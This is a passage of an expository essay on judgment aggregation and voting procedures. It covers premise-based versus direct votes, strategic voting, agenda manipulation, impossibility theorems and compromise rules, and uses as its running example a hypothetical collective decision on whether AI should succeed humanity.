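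For voters of lower competence, shared errors strengthen the case for a direct vote. With independent errors, the critical ratio at a competence of 0.6 grew without limit as the group grew. With a 10 per cent chance of illusion when C alone is false, the ratio is about 8 for 101 voters and cannot exceed 10. If succession has an even chance of being right, anyone who thinks wrongful acceptance is more than ten times as bad as wrongful refusal should therefore avoid the premise vote, however many people take part. If C, G and N were equally likely to be the false premise, and voters made no shared errors about G or N, the limit would be 30, but many people would consider human extinction more than 30 times as bad as wrongful refusal.

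*Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode a majority's advantage or even reverse it. Discussion among voters can still be worthwhile. According to the encyclopedia, it makes errors more alike by spreading the same sources through the group, but it also gives each person more to reason with. Suppose discussion raised competence on C from 0.45 to 0.6 and created the 10 per cent risk of a shared illusion. If C were the only false premise, the risk of wrongful acceptance in a premise vote with 101 voters would fall from 81 per cent to about 11 per cent, but adding voters could not reduce the remaining risk.

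### Does N have a correct answer?

All these calculations treat N as a claim that voters can get right or wrong. Moral realists would agree, because they think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. On their view, there would be an answer to whether extinction is bad enough to rule out succession, even if every voter got it wrong.

Estlund requires much less. He uses "moral truth" to mean only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. On this view, anyone who thinks extinction rules out succession already thinks N is false. Few voters who argued about N would deny that it could be false in this sense.

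Even if N has an answer, voters may not be able to find it. Realism is compatible with a competence of either 0.6 or 0.4 on N. Humans voting on their own extinction have an interest in rejecting N, while people who have spent their careers building AI may want to accept it. A whole society could share either bias.

It is also hard to see how anyone could measure competence on N. Alabert and Farré suggest estimating competence from past performance, such as how often higher courts overturn a judge's decisions. Nobody has a record of correct verdicts on whether extinction would be acceptable, and anyone compiling one would have to assume the answers. Suppose we think it equally likely that voters' competence on N is 0.6 or 0.4. In a large group, the majority is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second, so a majority for N does not change the probability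 that N is true, and adding more voters does not help.

A realist might prefer to leave N to moral experts. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he asks "what makes you boss?" and denies that knowing better entitles them to rule. On his view, even an expert who is right about N would still need to justify having the authority to decide it.

If instead there is no fact about N, and accepting or rejecting it only expresses what a person cares about, then neither competence on N nor the probability that a majority judges all three premises correctly has any meaning. Voters can still make mistakes about succession, because under the conjunctive rule succession is not right if AI would be unconscious or miserable, whatever anyone feels about extinction. A group that accepted it in those circumstances would have made a factual error with terrible consequences.

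We can keep the useful part of the calculations by treating only C and G as matters of accuracy and taking the voters' attitudes on N as given. Suppose there are 101 voters with a competence of 0.6 on C and G, of whom 61 firmly accept N. If C and G are both true, the premise vote accepts succession about 96 per cent of the time. In the direct vote, each of the 61 supports succession with probability 0.36, so succession gets about 22 votes and loses. If C is false and G is true, the premise vote accepts succession about 2 per cent of the time. The premise vote is therefore still much better than the direct vote at finding what most of these voters would want if they knew the facts. If most voters reject N, the premise vote always rejects succession.

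In the original three-voter example, this approach would treat the two-to-one votes for C and G as findings of fact. If all three voters accepted those findings, as Justice Kennedy accepted his colleagues' finding of coercion, Voters 2 and 3 would favour succession and Voter 1 would still oppose it because of N. A direct vote would then be the same as a vote on N. But with only three voters of modest competence, a two-to-one vote is weak evidence, and Voters 2 and 3 would have good reason not to defer to it.

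What most voters would want may also be the wrong standard. The encyclopedia discusses theories in which each voter has their own correct answer, either because interests differ or because moral facts are subjective. The correct answer for the group could then be whichever answer is correct for most people, or it could depend on how much each person has at stake. Sixty-one people might be mildly content for humanity to end, while the other 40 regard it as the worst possible outcome. A majority vote on N counts these attitudes equally.

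If N has no correct answer, one might still defend voting on it as the fairest way to settle a disagreement. Estlund doubts that fairness is enough, because tossing a coin is also fair and takes much less effort, yet hardly anyone would let a coin decide whether humanity should end. He takes our preference for votes over coins as a sign that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent. A sceptic about moral facts can reply that a vote, unlike a coin, responds to what people want. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a bare majority should be enough. On C and G, requiring more than a bare majority reduces wrongful acceptances but increases wrongful refusals. If there is no truth about N, a group could require two thirds or even unanimity on it without making its judgment of N any less accurate.

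## What if people vote strategically or someone shapes the questions?

Most of the results so far assume that people vote according to their beliefs and that the questions on the ballot are fixed. But someone who fears the end of humanity has a strong motive to vote for whatever prevents it, and whoever writes the questions may want a particular answer.

### Blocking succession with one false vote

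In the original three-voter example, an honest premise vote leads to succession. But Voter 1, who honestly rejects only N, can prevent this by voting no on C as well. Only Voter 3 then supports C, so it fails and the group refuses succession, as Voter 1 wanted.

Voters 2 and 3 can do the same, since each of them also accepts two premises that pass by a single vote. They don't need to know how the others will vote, because an opponent of succession who votes no on every premise may prevent it and can never help bring it about. If all three do this, they unanimously reject every premise, even though two of the three believe each one.

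In a direct vote, by contrast, voters can't gain by voting dishonestly if they care only that the group's verdict match their own judgment. The only question is whether AI should succeed humanity. Voter 1 thinks it shouldn't, and a false yes could only help the yes side. Likewise, a false no from a supporter could only help the no side.

However, not everyone wants the group to adopt their judgment. Dietrich and List describe an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to say so, because the group would then raise taxes on emissions. Similarly, someone who thinks succession is right but doesn't want to die might vote against it, and neither procedure prevents this.

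Under the conjunctive rule, only opponents of succession can gain from false votes on the premises, because supporters already vote yes on all of them. Strategic voting by a minority of opponents can therefore cancel the advantage that premise voting gives supporters. Suppose all three premises are true and a large electorate has a competence of 0.6. Then 60 per cent of voters accept any given premise, but only 21.6 per cent accept all three, so 38.4 per cent accept that premise and still oppose succession. If just over a quarter of the opponents vote no on everything, support for each premise falls below half, and the group wrongly refuses succession.

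### Voters who care about outcomes or reasons

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish outcome-oriented voters, who care only whether the group's judgment on the conclusion matches their own, from reason-oriented voters, who care only whether the group's judgments on the premises match their own.

A procedure is strategy-proof for a kind of voter if those voters can never get a result they prefer by misstating their judgments. The direct vote is strategy-proof for both kinds, but the premise vote is strategy-proof only for reason-oriented voters. If Voter 1 were reason-oriented, a false no on C would make the group reject a premise that Voter 1 wants it to accept. It would not change the result on G or N, because the group counts the votes on each premise separately.

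If all voters are outcome-oriented, the two procedures give the same judgment on succession in equilibrium. In a premise vote, supporters of succession do best by voting yes on every premise and opponents by voting no, so each premise gets exactly as many yes votes as succession would get in a direct vote. Dietrich and List call this surprising, because other writers treat the two procedures as opposites. They prove it for conjunctive and disjunctive rules, but the reasoning also covers the compensatory rule, since a yes on any of its premises can only help succession.

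So strategic voting can remove the divergence, but the premise votes then no longer show what people believe. Three opponents could vote unanimously that AI would not be conscious, even though two of them think it would be. That would defeat Pettit's purpose in having the group vote on reasons, which was to let critics hold the group to those reasons.

Whether more voters are outcome-oriented or reason-oriented is an empirical question. According to Dietrich and List, economists usually expect people to be outcome-oriented, while advocates of deliberative democracy often expect discussion to make them reason-oriented. Caring about the premises makes sense if the group's judgments on them will guide later decisions. But a group that accepts succession may have few later decisions to make, and most voters would surely care more about whether humanity survives than about the official answer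 on machine consciousness.

Dietrich and List also prove that any procedure meeting certain conditions is open to manipulation unless it is a dictatorship, in which one person's judgments always prevail. The conditions are that the procedure always gives complete and consistent answers on the premises, the conclusion and the connection rule, whatever consistent judgments the voters hold, and that each answer could go either way. Under any other such procedure, a voter can sometimes bring the group's answer on a question into line with their own by misreporting their judgments. The result does not apply to the direct vote because it gives no answers on the premises.

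### When everyone wants the right answer

De Clippel and Eliaz consider voters who have no conflict of interest. They all accept the same connection rule, want the correct decision and agree on how bad each kind of error would be. They disagree only because each has different, imperfect evidence. In an equilibrium, each voter does what is best for the group, given their own evidence and how the others vote. An equilibrium is symmetric if people with the same evidence vote the same way.

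Even these voters may have reason to vote against their own beliefs. A vote changes the result only if the other voters are evenly split, so a voter should consider how likely succession is to be right given an even split. Suppose 101 people with a competence of 0.6 vote directly on succession. Most honest voters would reject it, so a 50–50 split among the other 100 is very unlikely, but it is about eight million times as likely if succession is right as if exactly one premise is false. So if the others are honest, a voter who doubts C should still vote for succession, unless they initially gave it only a minuscule chance of being right.

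If everyone voted yes for this reason, however, the votes would carry no information. The voters need a compromise, such as the following:

- those who accept all three premises vote yes;
- those who accept exactly two vote yes with probability 0.76;
- everyone else votes no.

About 54 per cent then vote yes if all the premises are true, and about 45 per cent if one is false. Because these shares are on opposite sides of one half, a large enough electorate will almost certainly decide correctly. With honest votes, the shares would be 21.6 and 14.4 per cent, both below half. List's threshold of 0.794 applies only to honest voters, who cannot adjust their votes to put the two shares on opposite sides of one half.

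The economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1998 that when voters share a goal, the most accurate way for them all to vote is an equilibrium. De Clippel and Eliaz use this to show that large direct votes can be accurate for almost every way evidence could depend on the facts. If voters form their opinions on the premises independently, the conjunctive rule requires only that they be more likely to accept each premise when it is true than when it is false.

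Strategic voters can correct for a known bias. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept C if it is true and 55 per cent accept it if it is false. If everyone votes honestly, a majority accepts C in both cases. But if those who accept C vote for it only 80 per cent of the time, its support is 56 per cent when it is true and 44 per cent when it is false.

De Clippel and Eliaz also prove that the premise vote can reproduce every symmetric equilibrium of the direct vote. Each voter simply answers every premise the way they would have voted on succession. The premise vote's best equilibrium is therefore at least as good as the direct vote's. Bad equilibria carry over too. For example, if everyone always votes no, nobody can improve the outcome by changing only their own vote.

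The premise vote is sometimes strictly better. In one of their examples, three voters should accept a proposal if at least two of three premises are true. Their evidence is perfect except when only the first and third premises are true, in which case each voter has an even chance of missing one of them. A voter who sees only one true premise doesn't know whether there is another, so they have to guess in a direct vote. In a premise vote, they can report the premise they see and leave the others to report the one they may have missed. The best symmetric direct vote is wrong 17.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for an honest premise vote.

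The difference disappears as the group grows, but that may take many voters. With the compromise described above, 101 voters accept succession about 81 per cent of the time if it is right and 18 per cent of the time if one premise is false. In an honest premise vote, the figures are 94 and 2 per cent. With 1,001 voters, even the direct vote is right more than 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

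### Could a mass electorate vote this way?

The compromise works only if voters estimate each other's competence fairly accurately. In a very large electorate, the probability of 0.76 gives the right result only if competence is between about 0.57 and 0.69. If competence is lower, the electorate rejects succession even when succession is right. If competence is 0.7, slightly more than half vote for succession even when one premise is false, so the higher competence leads to the wrong result. An honest premise vote has no such upper limit on competence.

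Voters in a direct vote would also have to reason in an unfamiliar way, combining their own doubts with what they could infer from a tie that will almost certainly never happen. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, observe that people fail to recognise when two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence.

*Robust Information Aggregation Through Voting* notes that many theoretical studies have found this kind of collective accuracy fragile, and that rewarding people for voting correctly is generally not enough to secure it. In a national referendum, a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result that people can easily vote for other reasons. Someone who doubts that AI would be conscious may be unwilling to vote for human extinction, whatever a tie would imply. Members of a small committee might adjust their votes strategically to some extent, but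 the poor results of honest direct voting are probably a better guide to how a mass electorate would perform.

### When honest premise votes are best

Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, look for voting rules under which honest votes make the best possible use of everyone's evidence. They find that quota rules, such as simple majority, which accept a premise if it gets at least a fixed number of yes votes, do this in some cases but not in all. When a rule does this, McLennan's result implies that honest voting is also an equilibrium, so people who share a goal have no reason to vote dishonestly if the others vote honestly.

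An example in Bozbay's *Bargaining and Judgment Aggregation* (2012) shows what can go wrong. Suppose three voters already agree on N, have a competence of 0.7 on C and G, and care only about reaching the right conclusion. If C and G each start with an even chance of being true and each passes by two votes to one, each is 70 per cent likely to be true. The chance that both are true is 49 per cent, so the group should refuse succession. If one passes unanimously and the other by two to one, the chance rises to 65 per cent and the group should accept. No pair of fixed quotas on C and G produces both decisions. But if each premise starts with a 60 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true after two bare majorities is about 60 per cent, and an honest vote by simple majority is the best the group can do.

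When three premises start at even odds and each wins only a bare majority, each is as likely to be true as a single voter is to be right. If both errors are equally bad, simple majorities therefore make the best use of the evidence only if voters' competence is above 0.794, whatever the size of the group. Below that level, a large group still loses little by voting honestly, because bare majorities on all three premises are rare.

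A small group can lose more. If three voters with a competence of 0.6 all accept all three premises, each premise is 77 per cent likely to be true, but the chance that all three are true is only 46 per cent. A voter who accepts all the premises and wants the group to decide correctly should therefore vote no on at least one.

The result is simpler when voters want correct judgments on every premise as well as the conclusion. Bozbay proves that, with two premises, exactly one rule then makes the best use of honest votes, and it is a quota rule. That rule is simple majority if each premise is initially as likely to be true as false and voters recognise true and false premises equally well.

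The premises must also be logically independent. *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues* (Bozbay 2015) shows that if one combination of answers is impossible, no rule can make the best use of honest votes for people with this goal. This problem would arise if G were a plain claim that AI will be happy instead of a conditional. Someone might then have evidence against C and for G but be unable to report both on the ballot.

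### Choosing the questions

Even when everyone votes honestly, whoever writes the ballot can change the outcome. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank's board, who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree. The chair replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would raise prices. A different majority says yes to each, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

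A chair who favoured succession could do the same with N. In the next example, Voter 3 thinks a flourishing AI would make up for human extinction but a miserable one would not, and so rejects N.

| | C | G | N | "If G, then N" | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 3–0 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 |

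If the group votes on C, G and N, N fails and the group refuses succession, as it would in a direct vote. If the chair replaces N with "if AI would flourish, human extinction is not bad enough to rule succession out", all three pass. Together they imply N, so the group accepts succession. The new ballot looks fair because many people's view of N depends on whether AI would flourish. It also always produces a decision on succession, since the group refuses whenever G fails.

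The original three voters' premise votes would approve succession, but a chair who opposed it could reverse the result by changing the questions. The ballot would ask whether AI would be conscious and whether succession would be wrong even if it were. Voters 1 and 3 say yes to both. Voter 1 thinks succession would be wrong because of extinction, and Voter 3 because the AI would be miserable. Voter 2 says no to both, so the group concludes that succession is wrong. The second question merges G and N, which has the same effect as combining premises in the earlier splitting example.

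Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, shows that whoever sets the questions can change the outcome even when the old and new ballots settle the same propositions. Suppose everyone accepts N, Voter 1 accepts C and G, Voter 2 accepts only C, and Voter 3 accepts neither. G fails, so the group refuses succession. If G is replaced with the question of whether C and G are either both true or both false, Voters 1 and 3 say yes. Since C also passes, the answers imply G, and the group accepts succession.

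Dietrich considers it particularly bad if a chair can reverse a judgment that all the members share. Premise voting allows this. In the original example, all three people oppose succession, but a chair can get the group to endorse it by asking only about C, G and N. Ruling out such reversals would require the group's complete set of answers to always match those of at least one member, and in that example the group accepts all three premises although no member does.

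Ideally, a chair should also be unable to change the group's answer to one question by adding or removing others. Dietrich proves that for almost every set of questions, including C, G and N, only a dictatorship gives both kinds of protection while respecting unanimous ballots. The theorem optimistically assumes that the choice of questions does not affect what people believe. A direct vote avoids the difficulty by asking a single question, though the chair still chooses how to word it.

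To use these tricks, the chair needs a good idea of what the voters think and has to rely on them to vote honestly. In the example with the altered N, Voters 2 and 3 could defeat the chair by voting no on every question, including C, which they both believe.

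## Is there a better rule than either procedure?

A group that votes on the premises can approve succession even when every voter opposes it, and a group that votes directly on succession can reject it whatever the facts are. List and Pettit proved that no rule can avoid contradictions for every group if it decides each question only from the votes on that question and treats all voters and all questions alike.

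### The impossibility theorem

Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who vote on two independent propositions, on the claim that both are true, and on the denial of that claim. A group that already agrees on N meets these conditions if it votes on C, on G, and on whether both are true, since the last vote settles the question of succession.

The theorem sets three conditions for how the rule treats the votes:

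- universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of opinions, provided each voter answers every question consistently;
- anonymity: the result stays the same if voters swap ballots with one another;
- systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The group's answers must also be as rational as each voter's:

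- complete: the group accepts each proposition or its denial;
- consistent: it never accepts both;
- deductively closed: it accepts every proposition on the ballot that follows from those it has accepted.

No rule meets all six conditions. One set of ballots is enough to prove this for a group of three.

| | C | G | C and G | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
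| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so propositions with equal support must get the same answer. C, G and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because C and G cannot both be true if "not both" is. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "C and G", the negation of "not both", but that implies C, which the group has not accepted.

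The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even rules that follow the minority. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add voters in pairs, one who accepts both propositions and one who accepts neither, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even group, a similar set of ballots gives "C and G" and "not both" equal support, but the group must accept exactly one of them.

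The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because votes on other propositions decide the answer on succession. In the original three-voter example, two voters accept each premise, but all three reject the claim that succession is wrong. The conclusion-based procedure lacks completeness, because it leaves the group without a view on C, G or N. If the premises are on the group's agenda, it violates systematicity too, since majority voting settles only the question of succession.

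If succession were the only question, a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 would support deciding it by majority vote. List and Pettit contrast their own result with this theorem in a later paper. May showed that, for a single choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds properly when someone changes their vote. But a group that thinks wrongly accepting succession is much worse than wrongly refusing it has a reason not to treat the two options alike.

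Giving up anonymity also avoids the contradiction. List and Pettit suggest that a group could appoint someone to decide what it thinks whenever the majorities conflict, with a right of appeal if enough members object. Company directors have roughly this role. The arrangement is much less attractive here, because one person would decide whether humanity ended whenever the group was divided.

In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) concludes from such theorems that groups can combine their members' judgments in many ways, but none is ideal. Several of these ways fall between a premise vote and a direct vote.

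### Choosing a whole set of answers

Voters could choose among complete sets of answers instead of voting on one question at a time. Hartmann and Sprenger compare premise voting with a plurality rule of this kind, under which the set with the most supporters wins, even without a majority. They point out that councils already do something similar when they choose among draft motions that each give a decision and the reasons for it. Voters might choose between a motion for succession on the grounds that AI would be conscious and would flourish, and a motion against it on the grounds that AI would be conscious but would suffer.

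Their example has seven voters and two premises. Here it is with C and G as the premises and everyone agreed on N.

| | C | G | N | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1–3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Voters 4–5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Voters 6–7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–2 | yes, 5–2 | yes, 7–0 | no, 4–3 |

Voters 1 to 3 hold the same set of answers and each other set has only two supporters, so plurality voting leads to succession even though four of the seven voters reject it. Hartmann and Sprenger prefer premise voting overall. But a premise vote can produce a set of answers that hardly anyone holds, so they suggest using plurality voting instead where the whole set needs considerable support. Plurality voting ensures that at least one voter holds the winning set, but most voters may still reject the decision.

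The conjunctive rule makes this worse, because only one of the eight possible sets of answers to three premises favours succession. Supporters of succession all vote for that set, while opponents can split their votes among the other seven. In a large electorate, succession could win with just over an eighth of the vote.

Succession can even win under plurality voting when it loses both the premise vote and the direct vote. Suppose Voters 6 and 7 reject G as well as C. G then fails by four votes to three, and succession still loses the direct vote. But the set in favour of succession has three supporters and no other set has more than two, so succession wins.

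If Voters 6 and 7 now change their minds and accept C, they join Voters 4 and 5, who accept C and reject G. That set then has four supporters, so the group switches from accepting succession to refusing it, even though both voters moved closer to accepting it. Alabert and Farré class rules that behave like this as inadmissible, though "not completely irrational".

In the original three-voter example, each voter holds a different set, so all three sets tie. Hartmann and Sprenger break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered voter, here Voter 1, so the group would refuse succession because of human extinction. If Voter 2 had been first on the list, the group would have refused because AI would not be conscious.

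### Following the larger majority

Alabert and Farré propose a compromise called the path-by-path rule. With two premises, the group accepts the conclusion if more people accept both premises than reject the first, and more accept both than reject the second. The natural extension to three premises is to require that supporters of succession outnumber the opponents of C, the opponents of G and the opponents of N, each counted separately.

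Let *V* be the number of voters, *s* the number who accept succession and *m* the number who accept the least popular premise. The path-by-path rule requires *s* > *V* − *m*, or equivalently *m* > *V* − *s*. So the group accepts succession if the least popular premise has more supporters than succession has opponents. When the premise vote and the direct vote disagree, the rule follows whichever majority is larger.

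| | Supporters of the least popular premise | Opponents of succession | Path-by-path result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three voters | 2 | 3 | refuse |
| Two supporters of succession and three people who each reject a different premise | 4 | 3 | accept |
| Seven voters in the table above | 5 | 4 | accept |

The path-by-path rule is never stricter than a direct vote on succession or more lenient than the premise vote. If succession wins a direct vote, its opponents are a minority and every premise has majority support, so the path-by-path rule also accepts it. If the path-by-path rule accepts succession, the supporters of succession outnumber the opponents of each premise. Those supporters accept every premise, so each premise has a majority and the premise vote also accepts succession.

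With two premises and three or five voters, the path-by-path rule gives the same results as a direct vote. With three premises and five voters, the results can differ, as the middle row of the table shows. The rule overrules a direct vote only if every premise has passed by at least three votes, and it approves succession only if more than a quarter of the voters want it. Unlike a premise vote, it therefore cannot approve succession when every voter opposes it.

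Other rules give much the same result. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, start with the share of people who believe each proposition, then use the logical connections between propositions to revise those levels of support. An argument gives its conclusion only as much support as its least supported premise has. C, G and N together imply succession, so succession gets as much support as the least popular of the three. The support for rejecting succession is the share of people who oppose it, because no argument for rejection has more support than that. The group accepts whichever side has more support, so under the conjunctive rule the decision is the same as the path-by-path one, except that a tie leaves the question open.

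This method also gives the group a view of the premises. In the original three-voter example, it refuses succession and leaves C, G and N all undecided. C has two supporters. But C must be false if succession is wrong and G and N are both true, and the weakest part of that argument also has two supporters. This result seems to describe the group fairly, since it rejects succession without agreeing on a reason.

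The median rule, which Slavkovik also covers, picks the consistent set of answers that agrees with the most individual answers. Under the conjunctive rule, its result also depends on whether the least popular premise has more supporters than succession has opponents. When every premise has a majority, the strongest alternative to accepting everything is rejecting only the least popular premise and succession. The two sets differ only on those two questions, where accepting both agrees with *m* + *s* individual answers and rejecting both agrees with (*V* − *m*) + (*V* − *s*). Accepting everything therefore has more agreement exactly when *m* > *V* − *s*.

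Three different ideas of compromise agree, which is reassuring but doesn't make the compromise accurate. Alabert and Farré show that with two premises, if both kinds of error count equally, the premise vote is best, followed by the path-by-path rule and then the direct vote, at least for seven or more voters. If wrongful acceptance counts for more, any of the three can be best, depending on the voters' competence and how much more it counts.

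The path-by-path rule also shares a fault with the direct vote. It can give different results even when each premise has exactly the same support. Suppose C and G each pass by four votes to three. The rule approves succession if the same four people accept both premises, and refuses it otherwise.

### Requiring both votes to pass

A cautious group might decide to accept succession only if it wins both a premise vote and a direct vote. Under the conjunctive rule, this gives the same decisions as the direct vote alone, because whenever succession wins the direct vote, every premise passes too.

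Holding both votes could still be useful. In an ordinary premise vote, opponents of succession have a reason to vote no on premises they believe. If both votes have to pass, doing so doesn't help them, because a majority for succession is enough to pass every premise, however the opponents vote. People who care only about the decision can therefore answer the premise questions honestly without making the outcome they want less likely, and the group learns what its members believe.

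Under the compensatory rule, which lets flourishing make up for extinction, requiring both votes is stricter than using either alone. Succession can pass the direct vote and fail the premise vote, or the reverse, and requiring both rules it out in either case.

### Requiring larger majorities

A group can also limit the premise vote by requiring more than a bare majority for each premise. If more than five sixths of the voters must accept each of C, G and N, the group can never adopt succession against the wishes of most of its members. By the earlier count of "no" votes, fewer than half the voters can then reject one or more of the premises, so a majority accepts all three and supports succession.

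No lower threshold guarantees this in groups of every size. Five sixths of 11 is just over nine, so a group of 11 needs ten votes for each premise. If nine were enough, two people could reject C, two others G and another two N. All three premises would pass, but only five of the 11 voters would favour succession. With *k* premises under a conjunctive rule, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*k*), which is three quarters for two premises and nine tenths for five.

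Lower thresholds still offer some protection. If each of three premises needs more than a share *t* of the vote, succession can pass only if more than a share 3*t* − 2 of the voters favour it. With a two-thirds threshold, at least one voter must favour succession, so the group can't approve succession when every voter opposes it. With a three-quarters threshold, more than a quarter of the voters must favour it.

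A more general result of List's, which List and Pettit report, also gives a threshold of three quarters. If a group votes on *k* propositions and accepts one, or its denial, only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters do, the answers it accepts can never contradict one another. With C, G, N and succession on the ballot, *k* is four. However, the group may have no answer on some questions. List and Pettit warn that most groups could not function like this, because they would be in "suspended animation". A group considering succession is in an easier position, because humanity stays where it is if the group has no answer.

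Requiring a five-sixths majority on each premise prevents the premise vote from being more permissive than the direct vote, but it can make the premise vote much stricter. If 60 of 101 voters accept every premise and the rest accept none, succession passes under both the ordinary premise vote and the direct vote but fails under the five-sixths rule. In a group that size, 17 no votes on any one premise are enough to block succession.

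Wrongful refusals therefore become very common. The next table applies the earlier assumptions about independent voters to a group of five with a competence of 0.6, where a five-sixths majority requires all five votes. The last column gives the competence a very large group would need to accept succession reliably when succession is right.

| | Accepts if all three premises are true | Accepts if exactly one is false | Competence needed in a large group |
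|---|---|---|---|
| Premise vote | 31.8% | 14.8% | 0.50 |
| Plurality on whole sets | 27.4% | 14.7% | 0.50 |
| Path-by-path | 7.9% | 2.6% | 0.68 |
| Direct vote | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.79 |
| Five sixths on every premise | 0.05% | 0.006% | 0.83 |

Under the five-sixths rule, a group of five almost never accepts succession, whether or not succession is right. Making the voters more competent solves this only slowly. If succession is right, 11 people with a competence of 0.9 accept it 99.9 per cent of the time in an ordinary premise vote, 95 per cent in a direct vote and only 34 per cent under the five-sixths rule. A group that is worried enough about wrongful acceptance may still prefer the five-sixths rule, but by the cost test described earlier, such a group should often not hold a vote at all.

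Plurality voting does worse than the premise vote, because it wrongly accepts succession almost as often and correctly accepts it less often. The path-by-path rule makes little difference in a group of five, but in a large electorate it reaches the right answer at competences between 0.68 and 0.79, where a direct vote would wrongly refuse succession. It is still weaker than the premise vote at a competence of 0.6, because about 78 per cent of voters oppose succession when it is right and only about 60 per cent accept each premise.

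### Voting on the procedure

Since no rule is best for every purpose, a group could let its members choose one, as in Kornhauser and Sager's "metavote". Their 1993 article lists the factors mentioned earlier as relevant to this choice, along with whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, and how the choice would affect the management of the court and the courts below it.

Other legal scholars had proposed fixed rules. David Post and Steven Salop wanted courts always to vote issue by issue, with each judge accepting the majority's view on every issue even when they disagreed. John Rogers wanted every judge to vote for the outcome that followed from their own reasoning. In *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, Rogers says he was surprised by Post and Salop's proposal, and surprised again that Kornhauser and Sager wanted courts to vote regularly on whether to follow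 it.

Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, agrees with Kornhauser and Sager that different cases may call for different methods. American judges usually vote on outcomes, but they sometimes switch to voting on issues without explaining why, and colleagues in the same case may use different methods. Nash objects that a metavote on which method to use could itself produce considerable disagreement, and that the factors Kornhauser and Sager list make this more likely. Nash prefers clearer rules for the choice and a way to resolve any remaining disputes.

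A metavote on succession would add nothing if members knew when the two procedures disagree and cared only about the outcome. Under the conjunctive rule, the premise vote and the direct vote disagree only when most voters oppose succession. That majority would choose the direct vote, so the result would be the same as if the group had voted directly on succession.

Even if the metavote were held early, anyone with a view about succession would know which procedure favours their side, because a premise vote can only help supporters of succession. Judges setting a general policy for future cases, by contrast, cannot tell whether it will help the plaintiffs or defendants they sympathise with. The metavote would be more informative under the compensatory rule, where either side might gain, or among people who had not yet made up their minds. Undecided people could choose by considering which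 procedure is more accurate and which mistake is worse, though they might well disagree about that too.

### Which procedure people prefer

The psychologist Bonnefon ran what seems to have been the first experiment on how people choose between the procedures, reported in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007). The 1,092 participants read about seven company administrators who had to decide whether to move an employee to a new job. The job required someone who was young and met a second criterion. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought the employee met the second criterion, but only two thought both were true.

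Bonnefon varied two features of the story and assigned each participant to one version. The job was either highly coveted or one that nobody wanted. The second criterion was either speaking three languages, which is compatible with being young, or having strong experience managing teams, which young people are less likely to have. Participants rated the two procedures on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who preferred to vote on the criteria separately.

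| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Coveted job | 50% | 52% |
| Unwanted job | 35% | 42% |

People were more willing to vote on the criteria separately when this benefited the employee. They were also somewhat more willing when it was hard for one person to meet both criteria, perhaps because requiring most administrators to agree that the same person met both could leave the job unfilled. But simplicity mattered far more than either factor. Most people found a single vote on the whole question simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

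A follow-up, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), tested whether the same person would switch procedures when the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", with the same pattern of votes as before. Sixty-one per cent followed the separate votes and concluded that the employee was both. After two unrelated tasks, the same people saw the same pattern of votes on whether an employee was "incompetent" and "unmotivated", and only 45 per cent followed the separate votes.

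The second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and", which reverses the effect of the two procedures. Fifty-seven per cent followed the direct vote when it implied that the employee was competent or motivated, but only 44 per cent did when it implied that the employee was incompetent or unmotivated. Everyone saw the positive wording first, which might have influenced the results, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

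People may pick the procedure that avoids the mistake they fear. When the premises are joined by "and", a direct vote is less likely to result in someone being wrongly judged incompetent and unmotivated, while separate votes on the premises are less likely to result in someone competent and motivated being overlooked. If people approached succession this way, those who feared human extinction would choose the direct vote and those who feared losing a flourishing successor would choose separate votes. These choices would roughly match the cost test.

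However, Bonnefon could not tell whether participants were deliberately weighing errors or just reacting to the wording. If they were just reacting, whoever describes the choice could influence which procedure the group adopts. A metavote on how to recognise a "worthy successor" might produce a different result from one on how to approve human extinction, even if no member's opinions about C, G and N changed.
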